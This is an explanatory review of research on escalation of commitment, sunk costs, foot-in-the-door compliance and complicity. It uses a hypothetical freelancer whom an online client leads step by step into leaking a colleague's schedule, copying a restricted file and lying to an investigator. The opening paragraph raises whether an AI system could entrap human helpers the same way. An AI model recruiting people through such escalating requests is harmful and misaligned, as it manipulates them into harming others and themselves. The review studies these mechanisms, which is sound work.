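# Escalation of commitment and gradual entrapment in harmful projects

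## What gradual entrapment is

Gradual entrapment is a process in which a person moves by small steps into a course of action that she would have refused if asked to accept it all at once, and in which leaving gets harder with each step. Psychologists, economists, criminologists and lawyers have studied parts of it under several names, including escalation of commitment, the foot-in-the-door effect, obedience and complicity. Nearly all of their evidence concerns people dealing with other people. The question of whether an AI system could entrap human helpers in the same way is newer, and answers to it rely heavily on the older work.

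In a hypothetical case, a freelancer works three days a week in a company's office and does paid errands for an online client she knows only through messages. The client first asks her to collect public information about the company, such as press releases and the names of managers. Some weeks later the client asks when a colleague will be at his desk, and she passes on his schedule. Next the client asks for a file from a restricted folder, and she copies it. The company notices, and when an investigator questions her, she falsely says she never opened the folder, as the client asked her to. The client pays promptly throughout, and a little more each time. She would have deleted the first message if it had asked for all four things.

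The freelancer's story mixes three kinds of behavior that researchers have mostly studied separately. One is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing or wrong. A common explanation is sunk cost, the money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Some writers use "entrapment" for this behavior alone. Meerts's *Entrapment in Negotiation* cites a 1985 definition by the psychologists Joel Brockner and Jeffrey Rubin, in which people strengthen their commitment to a failing course to justify or recover what they have already put in. Gradual entrapment is broader because it includes work like the freelancer's errands, which pay and please the client but serve a troubling purpose.

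She also agrees to larger and larger requests. A ladder is a series of requests, each somewhat larger or more harmful than the last. The simplest ladder has two requests. Psychologists call this foot-in-the-door, where a small request comes first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. Neither request has to be harmful. For example, a canvasser might ask for a signature before asking for a donation.

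Finally, she takes part in growing harm. *Incrementalism*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, uses its title as the term for the slide from small, technical violations to serious wrongs. This slide can happen without an outside recruiter. Santa Clara University's *Ten Steps to Creating Evil Traps for Good People* gives the example of the telecommunications company WorldCom, where expenses wrongly booked as investments grew over 13 quarters to $3.8 billion. The distinction between these behaviors matters because evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. For example, an experiment on managers who keep funding a failing product gives no direct evidence about whether a person who has handed over a schedule will hand over a file.

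### What a step might change

Psychologists have two well-known accounts of how the earlier errands could make the freelancer readier for the next one. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's acts, which people are said to reduce by changing a belief. The freelancer thinks of herself as a decent colleague and has just passed on a colleague's schedule. She cannot take the act back, but she can decide that schedules are hardly secret. Changing one's beliefs so that past acts look reasonable or decent is called self-justification. *Vicarious Entrapment*, a paper on escalating investments, applies the idea to decision-makers who learn that a project has missed its goal. The news threatens their good opinion of themselves, so they invest more in the hope of proving the first decision right. Consistent with this, Barry Staw found in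 a 1976 experiment that people escalate less when they are not personally responsible for that decision.

In the other account, Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own actions and need not feel any discomfort. After two errands, the freelancer may conclude that she is someone who helps this client. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, explains foot-in-the-door this way. The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outside, but dissonance should be strongest when an act clashes with a firm belief, and self-perception when the person had no settled view beforehand.

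A step can also change the freelancer's situation without changing her attitudes. Lock-in means external penalties for leaving that past participation has created, such as legal liability, lost pay or exposure to blackmail. Once she has copied the file, she could lose her job over it, and the client could make that happen. She may then lie to the investigator even if she regrets everything she has done.

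### From dupe to accomplice

How much the freelancer is to blame depends partly on what she knows. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set out the minimum conditions for complicity in a wrong. The helper's contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. She must know, or be culpable for not knowing, that her act contributes to what someone else is doing and that this is wrong. She need not share the other person's purpose. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are more than complicit on this view. In a summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin call each of them a co-principal who bears full responsibility for the outcome.

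Helpers who meet these conditions can differ in how much they know. A dupe does not know what the help is for. The freelancer is a dupe while she collects press releases, and it would be harsh to blame her for failing to guess. She has surely become a knowing accomplice by the time she lies to the investigator. Between the two is the half-knowing helper, who has seen enough to suspect and prefers not to find out. American courts call one version of this state willful blindness. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough. The freelancer does not meet the test if the possibility of harm never occurs to her, but she does if she strongly suspects that the client means to harm her colleague and deletes unread the message that would explain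 the request.

Investigators of money laundering use much the same scale. A money mule is a person who moves funds for someone else, often a criminal. In *Money Mules*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) divides mules into the unwitting, who believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer; the witting, who ignore warning signs; and the complicit, who know their role and may recruit others. IC3 reserves "complicit" for the last group, but many witting mules would also be complicit under Lepora and Goodin's conditions. According to IC3, witting mules generally began as unwitting ones. It gives no figures, so this claim rests on investigators' experience with actual mules rather than a measured rate. The U.S. Department of Justice says unwitting mules are motivated by trust that the job or romance is real, and witting mules by money or an unwillingness to acknowledge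 their role.

That unwillingness suggests how a series of errands could gradually entrap the freelancer. Each errand gives her more evidence about the client, but also more to lose by examining it honestly, since what she finds would now reflect on what she has already done. Her knowledge and the size of her contribution need not grow together, however. Lepora and Goodin grade contributions by how proximate, reversible and frequent they are, and someone who has been completely deceived can make a large one.

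### The central claim and its rivals

The central, testable claim is that a person who reached step *n* through the earlier steps is more likely to take it than a similar person asked for it cold. A cold request is a large request with no smaller one before it. If half of the people who go through the earlier steps end up copying the file, that is little evidence for the claim unless we also know how many would have copied it if the client had simply asked.

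Most of the difficulty is in the word "similar". Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 would copy the file for this client regardless of any earlier request, and 70 never would. If the client asks all 100 for the file first, 30 comply. If the client asks for the schedule first, the 30 willing people pass it on, and so do 20 of the others, who would refuse only the file. The client then asks these 50 for the file, and 30 of them copy it. Compliance rises from 30 percent to 60 percent because the first request screened out 50 people who would have refused the file, not because anyone became more willing to copy it.

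The main rival explanation is that those who stay were willing from the start. Economists and criminologists know this problem well. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why people who have experienced an event, such as a spell of employment, are more likely to experience it again, and he illustrated the possible answers with urns. Each person draws a ball from an urn, and the event happens if the ball is red rather than black. In one version, people have urns with different mixtures and put every ball back. Someone who has drawn red three times will probably draw red again, but only because her urn probably holds many red balls. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence. In another version, all the urns start out the same and each red draw adds more red balls, so the past event itself raises the chance of the next one. This is true state dependence. If an urn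 starts with five red and five black balls and gains two red ones at every red draw, the chance of red is 50 percent at first, 58 percent after one red draw and 64 percent after two. In a further variant, a single black draw removes all the red balls added during the latest run of red draws. The equivalent on a ladder would be a refusal that cancels the effect of a person's earlier compliance.

Both processes can happen at once. Heckman found that past work made married women beyond their childbearing years more likely to be working now, even after he allowed for differences between them, but that estimates that handled those differences poorly greatly overstated the effect. Nagin and Paternoster (2000) describe the same two explanations for repeated offending in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*. Some people may have a lasting disposition to crime, or committing crime may weaken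 the restraints on committing more. Mancino, Navarro and Rivers found evidence of both among serious young offenders in *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*. Ladders probably also work both by changing people and by sorting them.

An experimenter can separate the two more cleanly than someone working from records. She randomly assigns people to the ladder or the cold request, which makes the groups similar on average, and then counts everyone, including those who left the ladder early. In the example above, that count is 30 out of 100 in both groups, so the apparent effect disappears. This method may understate the ladder's effect, because it counts as refusals people who refused the schedule but might have agreed to a plain request for the file.

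Random assignment does not rule out the other rival explanations. One is pay. The freelancer's fee rose with every errand, so a fair cold request would have to offer the fee she got for the file. Another is authority, because people may obey a boss or an official whether the order comes early or late. The person asking must therefore have the same standing in both groups. Authority could also explain the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks. A third is familiarity, since the client is no longer a stranger after three errands. One remedy is a comparison group that does the same number of errands for the same client, all of them harmless, before the large request.

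Another possible explanation is ignorance. Perhaps the freelancer passed on the schedule only because she didn't know what it was for, and would have stopped if someone had told her. In that case, the gradual steps hid the purpose from her without making her more willing to help. A recruiter might not care about the difference, but it would change the remedy, because telling her the purpose would be enough. Researchers can test this explanation by telling both groups the same thing about the purpose and seeing whether the gap between them remains.

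Heckman notes that past experience may alter preferences, prices or constraints, and even a clean result from a comparison with a cold request would not show which. Self-justification would count as a change in preferences, and lock-in as a change in prices or constraints. The freelancer's last step is not really the same request as its cold version, because the risks differ. Someone asked cold to lie about a file that a stranger copied risks trouble only by lying, whereas the freelancer would be confessing by telling the truth.

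American criminal law has had to deal with a version of this problem, under the confusing name of entrapment. The legal term is much narrower than the psychological one. It is a defense with two elements, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment* gives as inducement by the government and the defendant's lack of predisposition to the crime. The freelancer could not use it on account of a private client. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer in treatment for addiction kept asking a reluctant fellow patient to get him drugs. The Court wanted a line between the trap for the "unwary innocent" and the trap for the "unwary criminal", which is the question of who was willing from the start. (The informer repeated his request and did not raise it, so the case shows persistence and not a ladder.)

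*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) comes closer. Undercover agents sent a man surveys and letters for 26 months before he placed an illegal order. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The prosecution had to prove that he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents first approached him. The majority wrote that the entrapment defense would probably have failed if he had promptly accepted a plain offer. It accepted that he was willing by the time he ordered, but held that the government had not shown that his willingness was independent of its letters. A court has to decide this for a single defendant, and cannot observe how he would have responded without the earlier contact. Experimenters can at least test the effect in groups, by making the same request with and without the earlier steps.

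### How researchers measure the effect

When the outcome is yes or no, the simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. If 30 percent of people copy the file when that is the first thing asked of them, and 50 percent do so after a series of smaller requests, the difference is 20 percentage points. The same result can be described as an increase of two-thirds, which sounds more impressive.

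For outcomes on a scale, such as the amount of money a person invests, researchers often report *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when there is no effect.

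The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.1 is usually called small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. For two groups of equal size, *r* is roughly *d* divided by the square root of *d*² + 4, so a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24. The 20-point difference in copying the file, again with equal groups, corresponds to an *r* of about 0.2, so a "small" correlation can represent a difference of 20 people in every 100.

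These numbers are only as reliable as the studies behind them. Journals have tended to favor striking results, and researchers who try several analyses can report only the one that worked. In a preregistered replication, researchers file a public record of their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis, then repeat an earlier study with new participants. This guards against some of these problems. A large replication of this kind that finds no effect usually counts for more than a few small early successes. Any changes the new team made are still worth checking, since a request that seemed trivial to people in 1966 may look like a scam today.

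## Why people keep investing in a failing course

Suppose a company has spent $9 million developing a product and needs another $1 million to finish it. A competitor launches something better, and the managers now expect their own product to earn only $600,000. They will lose $9 million if they stop and $9.4 million if they finish. The $9 million is already spent either way, so it should not affect the decision. The managers should stop, because the next $1 million would bring in only $600,000. The same would be true if the earlier work had cost $90 million or nothing.

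Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, but Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give examples of how hard that is. In 1981, two U.S. senators defended the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway on the grounds that stopping would waste the money already spent on it. An executive in the nuclear industry hoped to use the same reasoning against his opponents by getting new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed, because he thought nobody would stop them after that. One party can therefore create sunk costs deliberately to bind another.

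### When persisting is rational

Under the economists' rule, managers should sometimes continue. If the finished product would earn $1.5 million, more than the remaining cost, they should finish it even though the project as a whole will lose $8.5 million. The remaining cost is often small late in a project, so a project that nobody would start today can still be worth completing. An observer who knows only that a project is losing money can't tell whether the managers are wrong to continue.

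Persisting can also buy information. Suppose a $100,000 trial has a one-in-five chance of revealing a market worth $1 million after all remaining costs. The trial is worth $200,000 on average, twice its price, although it will probably fail. Waiting for a late bus can have a similar logic. Arkes and Blumer cite an argument by Northcraft and Wolf that more waiting makes it likelier that the bus will come, so patience is not necessarily a sunk cost error. (A very long wait is also evidence that the bus isn't running.)

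A third reason is reputation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, point out that a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, which can be sensible for her even if it is wasteful for the firm.

An experiment on sunk costs therefore has to vary what people have already invested while holding future costs and benefits constant. This design resembles the comparison between a ladder and a cold request, and is as easy to get wrong.

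### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* started the modern research on escalation. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a fictional company with declining earnings. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students studied ten years of sales and profit figures and chose a division. The other half read that another executive had already chosen.

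The story then jumped forward five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank further, and others learned the reverse. Staw gave everyone $20 million to split between the two divisions and measured how much went to the one that had received the first investment. The averages were roughly as follows.

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
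|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Another executive | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

In Staw's experiment, bad results raised the next allocation to the chosen division by almost $4 million among students who had made the first choice themselves, and by only about $1 million among the rest. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification. Even students whose own choice had done badly hedged, putting about $7 million into the other division.

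These students did not clearly choose badly. Armstrong and colleagues note that the case gave too little information to work out which division would earn more on the new money, and that a student could rationally justify investing in either. Five years of losses might mean that a division is hopeless or that it needs more funding. This objection is less of a problem for the comparison between responsible students and the others, because both groups saw the same results.

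That comparison has a different weakness, because choosing a division sorts students by what they prefer. Students who chose consumer products presumably saw some promise in that division, while many of those who read that another executive had chosen it would have preferred the industrial division. The responsible group may have invested more because it contained more people who believed in consumer products all along, a difference that random assignment does not remove.

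### Attempts to repeat it

Later results have been much less clear. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, with 96 people. According to Armstrong and colleagues, these participants put 46 percent of the money back into the failing project, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's study. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials, changed the subject from research to advertising or product design, and had all participants make the first choice themselves. Across seven comparisons with 365 people, participants reinvested an average of 54 percent after bad results and 55 percent after good ones. In five of the seven, they reinvested less after bad results than after good ones.

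Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, stayed closer to the original. They translated Staw's scenario into Polish, recruited 425 people and kept 365 after removing those who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Personal responsibility made no detectable difference, either by itself or in combination with bad results. Participants gave somewhat more to the project that was doing well. Staw's students had done the opposite, giving more to the division that was doing badly, although Białek and colleagues call the two findings consistent.

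This is strong evidence against a large and general effect, though the replication was not exact. Staw had asked the responsible students to explain their first choice in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it would also affect how well people remembered the information. But if people escalate because they need to defend a decision, writing down their reasons might strengthen the effect. The study also had less power to detect an effect confined to one of its four groups than a difference between two halves of the sample.

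Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) re-examined the effect with the methods of experimental economics and found that people responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's paper, lists Białek's failed replication and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supported Staw's findings.

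Responsibility also matters in at least one setting with real money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) tested 51 people in Germany, who each played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. At each stage, players could pay to reveal another card or drop out. In half of the rounds, the computer had already made the early investments. Players were more likely to pay for another card when they had made the previous investment themselves, even after the analysis controlled for the probability of losing. They also dropped out more often in later stages, when they had more points at stake, but this is weak evidence about sunk costs because each new card cost twice as much as the one before.

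These studies suggest that being responsible for a failing choice can make people persist with it, but not reliably. Staw's $4 million difference is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

### Theater tickets and an unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of sunk costs more directly by randomly varying the price for the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theater. Some paid the full $15, while others received a discount of $2 or $7. After excluding six people who were buying as couples, the researchers used color-coded ticket stubs to count how many tickets each group used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

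The design is excellent, since everyone held the same tickets and only the past payment varied, but the result is less certain than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were significant only in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in just the predicted direction. People who had saved $7 also went about as often as people who had saved $2, whereas a simple sunk cost account predicts that they would go less.

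Arkes and Blumer's best-known result comes from a questionnaire. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million budget developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when another firm began selling a faster, cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) chose to spend the last 10 percent of the budget. Another group read that an employee had suggested spending $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, with the superior rival already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17 percent) agreed.

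The second group works like a cold request, but the two versions differ in completion as well as in money already spent, since one plane is nearly finished and the other is only an idea. In *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (2005), Hoelzl and Loewenstein review later experiments that varied spending and completion separately. They found robust effects of completion and none of sunk cost. A wish to finish things therefore probably explains part of the gap in the aircraft study.

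Another scenario in Arkes and Blumer's paper shows how easily such questionnaires can mislead. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. More than half, 33 of 61, chose Michigan. In a later version, students imagined that a radio station had offered them either trip for free, so they had no sunk cost. Just over half, 44 of 86, still chose the $100 trip. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

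### Games that trap people

Joel Brockner and Jeffrey Rubin studied situations in which costs mount continuously while a person waits for a reward. Hoelzl and Loewenstein describe a 1979 experiment that Brockner and Rubin ran with Myril Shaw. Each player started with $4 and watched a counter that could climb from 1 to 500. Every tick cost the player one cent, and the player would win $2 when the counter reached a randomly chosen number. After every 20 ticks, the experimenters asked whether the player wanted to continue. Brockner and his colleagues interpreted staying in as entrapment.

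Judged by expected value, the players' persistence looks less irrational. If every number is equally likely to win, the first tick has a 1-in-500 chance of paying $2, so it is worth 0.4 cents but costs 1 cent. After 300 ticks without a win, only 200 numbers remain and the next tick is worth exactly its price. After 350, it is worth about 1.3 cents, so a player who has unwisely come that far should keep going. Chip Heath made this objection in 1995, arguing that the game showed people quitting too early, if anything. His own experiments found that people who set a budget often stop once they have spent it, even when the next investment would pay, so past spending can lead people to quit too early as well as to continue too long.

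In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a harsher trap, the dollar auction. A seller offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. For example, two bidders, Anna and Ben, might raise each other in steps of 25 cents.

| Bid | Bidder | Outcome for the bidder if she or he stops instead | Outcome if this bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
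| $0.25 | Anna | $0 | gains $0.75 |
| $0.50 | Ben | $0 | gains $0.50 |
| $0.75 | Anna | loses $0.25 | gains $0.25 |
| $1.00 | Ben | loses $0.50 | breaks even |
| $1.25 | Anna | loses $0.75 | loses $0.25 |
| $1.50 | Ben | loses $1.00 | loses $0.50 |

Anna opens because a dollar for a quarter is a bargain, and Ben joins because 50 cents is still a good price. Anna's second bid, 75 cents, guarantees the seller a profit, because the two bidders now owe $1.25 between them. Ben then bids a dollar, which can't earn him anything but would save him from losing 50 cents. Anna offers $1.25 for the dollar, since losing 25 cents is better than losing 75. If she gives up after Ben's next bid, he pays $1.50 for the dollar, she pays $1.25 for nothing, and the seller collects $2.75. Shubik wrote that totals of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

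Both bidders can keep raising without making a sunk cost error. Once both have bid, each raise adds 50 cents to what the bidder will owe and wins a dollar if the other quits, so raising is a good bet whenever the other bidder is more likely than not to quit. This holds whether the bidding has reached 75 cents or $7. Smaller steps make the trap worse. With five-cent bids, a raise adds only 10 cents, so it is a good bet even if the chance that the other bidder will quit is just over one in ten.

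Anna and Ben can thus each end up paying more than a dollar even if they consider only future gains and losses, as the economists advise. Their mistake was to enter without considering how the bidding would end, or to assume that the other would quit first. The auction shows how a series of individually defensible steps can lead to an outcome both people would have refused at the start. But it depends on a rival and on a rule that makes losers pay, and many failing projects have neither.

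### Competing explanations

Self-justification, the need to defend a choice one has made, remains the most prominent explanation for escalation. The main challenge to it is that people may keep investing because they preferred their initial choice all along. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2009 that this preference fully accounted for the effect of responsibility. In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found that such preferences had too small an effect on escalation to explain the effect of responsibility. They also found no more escalation in studies where people made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned it to them. The second result counts against the preference explanation, but it is also a problem for self-justification,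 because people should feel more need to defend a choice they actually made. In later poker experiments, responsibility and preference both made people keep paying.

Another explanation is that people take more risks after losses. This idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty. In the theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in dollars. Someone who accepts a $100 loss feels a pain of 10. If she instead bets another $100 at double or nothing, she has a 40 percent chance of getting back to zero and a 60 percent chance of being $200 down, which would feel like 14.1. The average pain of the bet is about 8.5, so she takes it, even though it loses $20 on average. If the pleasure of gains follows the same rule, someone who has lost nothing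 would turn the bet down.

Prospect theory explains why someone who has lost money might make an investment they would otherwise refuse. Consistent with this, Arkes and Blumer note that racetrack bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. In the poker experiments, people also kept paying more often when outcomes were described as losses than when they were described as gains. The theory explains Staw's result less well, since students who inherited the failing division saw the same losses as those who had chosen it. One could reply that only the students who had chosen the division felt the losses as their own, but then responsibility explains much of the effect.

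Arkes and Blumer's preferred explanation was that people dislike waste. They asked students to imagine owning two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 said they would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. In another scenario, a bankrupt competitor offers a printing company a superb press for $10,000. Of the students told that the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77 percent would buy the press, compared with 53 percent of those told it had just spent the same sum on another press. A wish not to look wasteful made some people turn down a good purchase. Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* retested three of Arkes's later studies and replicated two. But the preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that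 people persisted more after investing effort even when quitting would have wasted nothing.

People may also become attached to what they have. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work for a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. About 23 percent kept the worse ticket. The endowment effect, a tendency to value things more because one owns them, explained only about a third of this. In a gambling game that Hoelzl and Loewenstein ran with 84 pairs of players, people kept investing for longer if another player could take over their position and perhaps benefit from their exit, or if they would learn what they had missed by quitting.

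Nearness to completion probably accounts for much of the aircraft result, but favoring a nearly finished project is hard to classify as an error, because a project that is 90 percent complete usually needs less money to finish than one that is 10 percent complete. The preference is a bias only if it persists when the remaining costs and benefits are equal.

### Saving face

People may also persist because of what others will think of them. Sleesman and colleagues complained that researchers had concentrated on projects and individual psychology and neglected social and structural causes. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments on the social side. In one, 429 people read about a chief executive whose product was 90 percent complete when a competitor launched a better one. The executive either finished the product or cut the company's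 losses. Readers rated the executive who finished as having more integrity and more goodwill, with a *d* of about 0.4 for each. The difference in competence ratings was smaller and not significant.

The next experiment tested whether people would back this impression with money. The 602 participants learned how another player, whom the researchers had invented, had decided the same case. They could then send the player some of their own money, which the researchers would triple, and the player could return any amount. Participants sent about 60 percent of their money to players who had escalated and 47 percent to those who had not, a difference Dorison and colleagues report as 29 percent.

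This trust was partly justified. In the last experiment, 1,589 people made the business decision themselves and then chose how much to return. Those who escalated returned 35 percent, and those who cut their losses returned 31 percent. This does not show that escalating makes people trustworthy, since people who value consistency may be more inclined both to escalate and to return more.

Dorison and colleagues also told some participants that others would see their decision, and this made no detectable difference to how many escalated. They suggest that people may have internalized what others would think and so act on it even without an audience. In the preprint on waste-free sunk costs, however, people persisted more when they believed a partner could see them. Whether or not people escalate to impress others, quitting can make others trust them less. A manager who abandons a failing project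 for good reasons may look unreliable to people who have never seen the figures.

### Losses and harm

In nearly all of these experiments, the only harm from continuing is that the decision-maker or her company loses money or time, much of it imaginary. The freelancer in the opening example has lost nothing and so has no failing investment to rescue. Self-justification might still keep her going, but it is less clear that a dislike of waste or a willingness to take risks after losses would.

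Most research in this field examines why people waste their own money or their employer's, but some work comes closer to the subject of harm. Białek and colleagues cite research on doctors who continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for a new patient with the same symptoms. They also cite *Wronging past rights*, a 2019 paper in which Meyers and others found that sunk costs can distort moral judgment, making people more willing to continue a harmful act that no longer serves any purpose.

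## How a small request prepares for a larger one

The freelancer has a client who keeps asking, whereas in most of the sunk cost experiments nobody urged people to continue. Psychologists have studied successive requests since the 1960s, usually with a small request followed by a larger one, both for a harmless purpose. In the standard design, a comparison group receives the larger request without the small one first.

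### The soap survey and the lawn sign

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, reported two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a man phoned women at home, said he was from a consumers' group and asked eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called each woman again and asked to send five or six men to her house for two hours to list every household product she owned, free to look through her cupboards. Of these women, 52.8 percent agreed, compared with 22.2 percent of those who received only the second call.

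Two other groups help to explain the gap. In one, the caller asked women whether they would answer the questions, but told those who agreed that he was only lining people up for now. Later, 33.3 percent of this group agreed to the search. In the other, he described his organization and the survey but asked for nothing, and 27.8 percent later agreed to the search. That is close to the rate for the cold request, so familiarity with the caller cannot explain much of the effect. Answering the questions seems to have mattered more than agreeing to answer them, but this is less certain because the difference is between 19 of 36 women and 12 of 36, which chance alone could produce.

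Freedman and Fraser also handled the sorting problem properly by keeping the women who refused even the soap questions in the count. About a third of the women refused, and none of them later agreed to the search. Excluding them would have raised the compliance rate to nearly 80 percent.

In the second experiment, a visitor asked residents for one of four small favors, and a control group got no first visit. About two weeks later, a different person, who claimed to represent a different organization, asked everyone to allow a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. A photograph showed the badly lettered sign hiding much of a house.

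| First request | Agreed to the lawn sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

The last petition had nothing to do with driving or signs, and a different person had brought it to the door, yet people who had been asked to sign it agreed to the larger request almost three times as often as people who had received no earlier request. Each group had only 19 to 25 people, so one person could change its percentage by four or five points, but that is far too little to explain the gap.

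### Why a small request might help

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor may come to see themselves as people who support good causes and agree to strangers' requests. This is essentially self-perception, and it explains why the second request could come from someone else. It also predicts that payment should weaken the effect, because a person who was paid to sign a petition can attribute signing to the money. In a 1984 meta-analysis, James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon found that the technique worked better when the first request came without an incentive. The freelancer's client pays for every errand, so self-perception may influence her less than it did the Palo Alto residents.

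Other evidence fits this account less easily. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless, then phoned a few days later to ask for help with a food drive. The letter increased compliance only among students with a clear and stable idea of who they were. One might expect the opposite, since people who are unsure of themselves should have more to learn from their own behavior. Perhaps they do infer something about themselves from signing, but the inference does not last several days.

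A second possible mechanism is that people want their next answer to be consistent with their last one, whether or not they have changed their view of themselves. If so, the effect should depend on how much a person values consistency, as Guadagno, Asher and colleagues found in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (2001). Students with a strong preference for consistency complied more after a small request, even when the large one followed immediately. Among students with a weak preference, the first request could reduce compliance.

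People can have this wish for consistency without feeling the discomfort of cognitive dissonance. Answering questions about soap hardly clashes with anyone's beliefs, so dissonance is a poor explanation for the Palo Alto results. The evidence for dissonance theory has also weakened. In a classic type of dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own views, and those who feel free to refuse are expected to change their minds more than those who don't. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested this prediction with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, and the main analyses did not support it.

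People might also learn something about helping rather than about themselves. Someone who has answered eight questions without any trouble may expect the next request to be painless too. This account predicts that people will rate helping differently but not themselves, which Robert Rittle reported in a 1981 experiment. It also predicts that payment should not matter much, because a paid favor can be as painless as an unpaid one. However, if people learn only about the kind of request they agreed to, signing a petition about scenery should not make them more willing to put a billboard on their lawn.

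Finally, people may feel a bond with the person who asked. This would require the same person to make both requests, but Freedman and Fraser's second experiment shows that the effect can occur when different people make them. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) describes an experiment without face-to-face contact, conducted on a humanitarian organization's website with 1,008 people contacted through email lists. Those who were first asked to sign a petition complied more with a later donation request than those who saw the donation request immediately.

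Having the same person make both requests can even reduce compliance. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both who made the second request and whether it came immediately or two days later. A small first request increased compliance in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where the same person made the larger request immediately, people agreed less often than if they had received only the large request. A likely reason is reactance, a tendency to resist when one feels pressured. The website's second request also came immediately but did not backfire, perhaps because a web page puts less pressure on people than a person does.

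### What strengthens or reverses the effect

Burger (1999) reviewed the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and concluded that no single mechanism explains how a small request affects the response to a larger one. He listed self-perception, reactance, conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment, and argued that a first request can set off several of these at once. Some make agreement to the larger request more likely and others make it less likely, so the result depends on the details of the situation.

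According to Burger, the technique works best when people actually carry out the first request, when it takes more than minimal effort, when someone tells them how helpful they are, and when the second request looks like a continuation of the first. It works less well if people learn that few others have agreed, because conforming then means refusing. It can backfire if the first request is so large that people turn it down, since they may then see themselves as unwilling to help. It can also backfire if the same person makes the second request soon after the first.

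This account is appealing because it fits nearly every result, but that is also its weakness. Since some of its six processes raise compliance and others lower it, a researcher can explain a success, a null result or a reversal after the fact. The better evidence for it comes from experiments like Chartrand's that vary one of the conditions directly.

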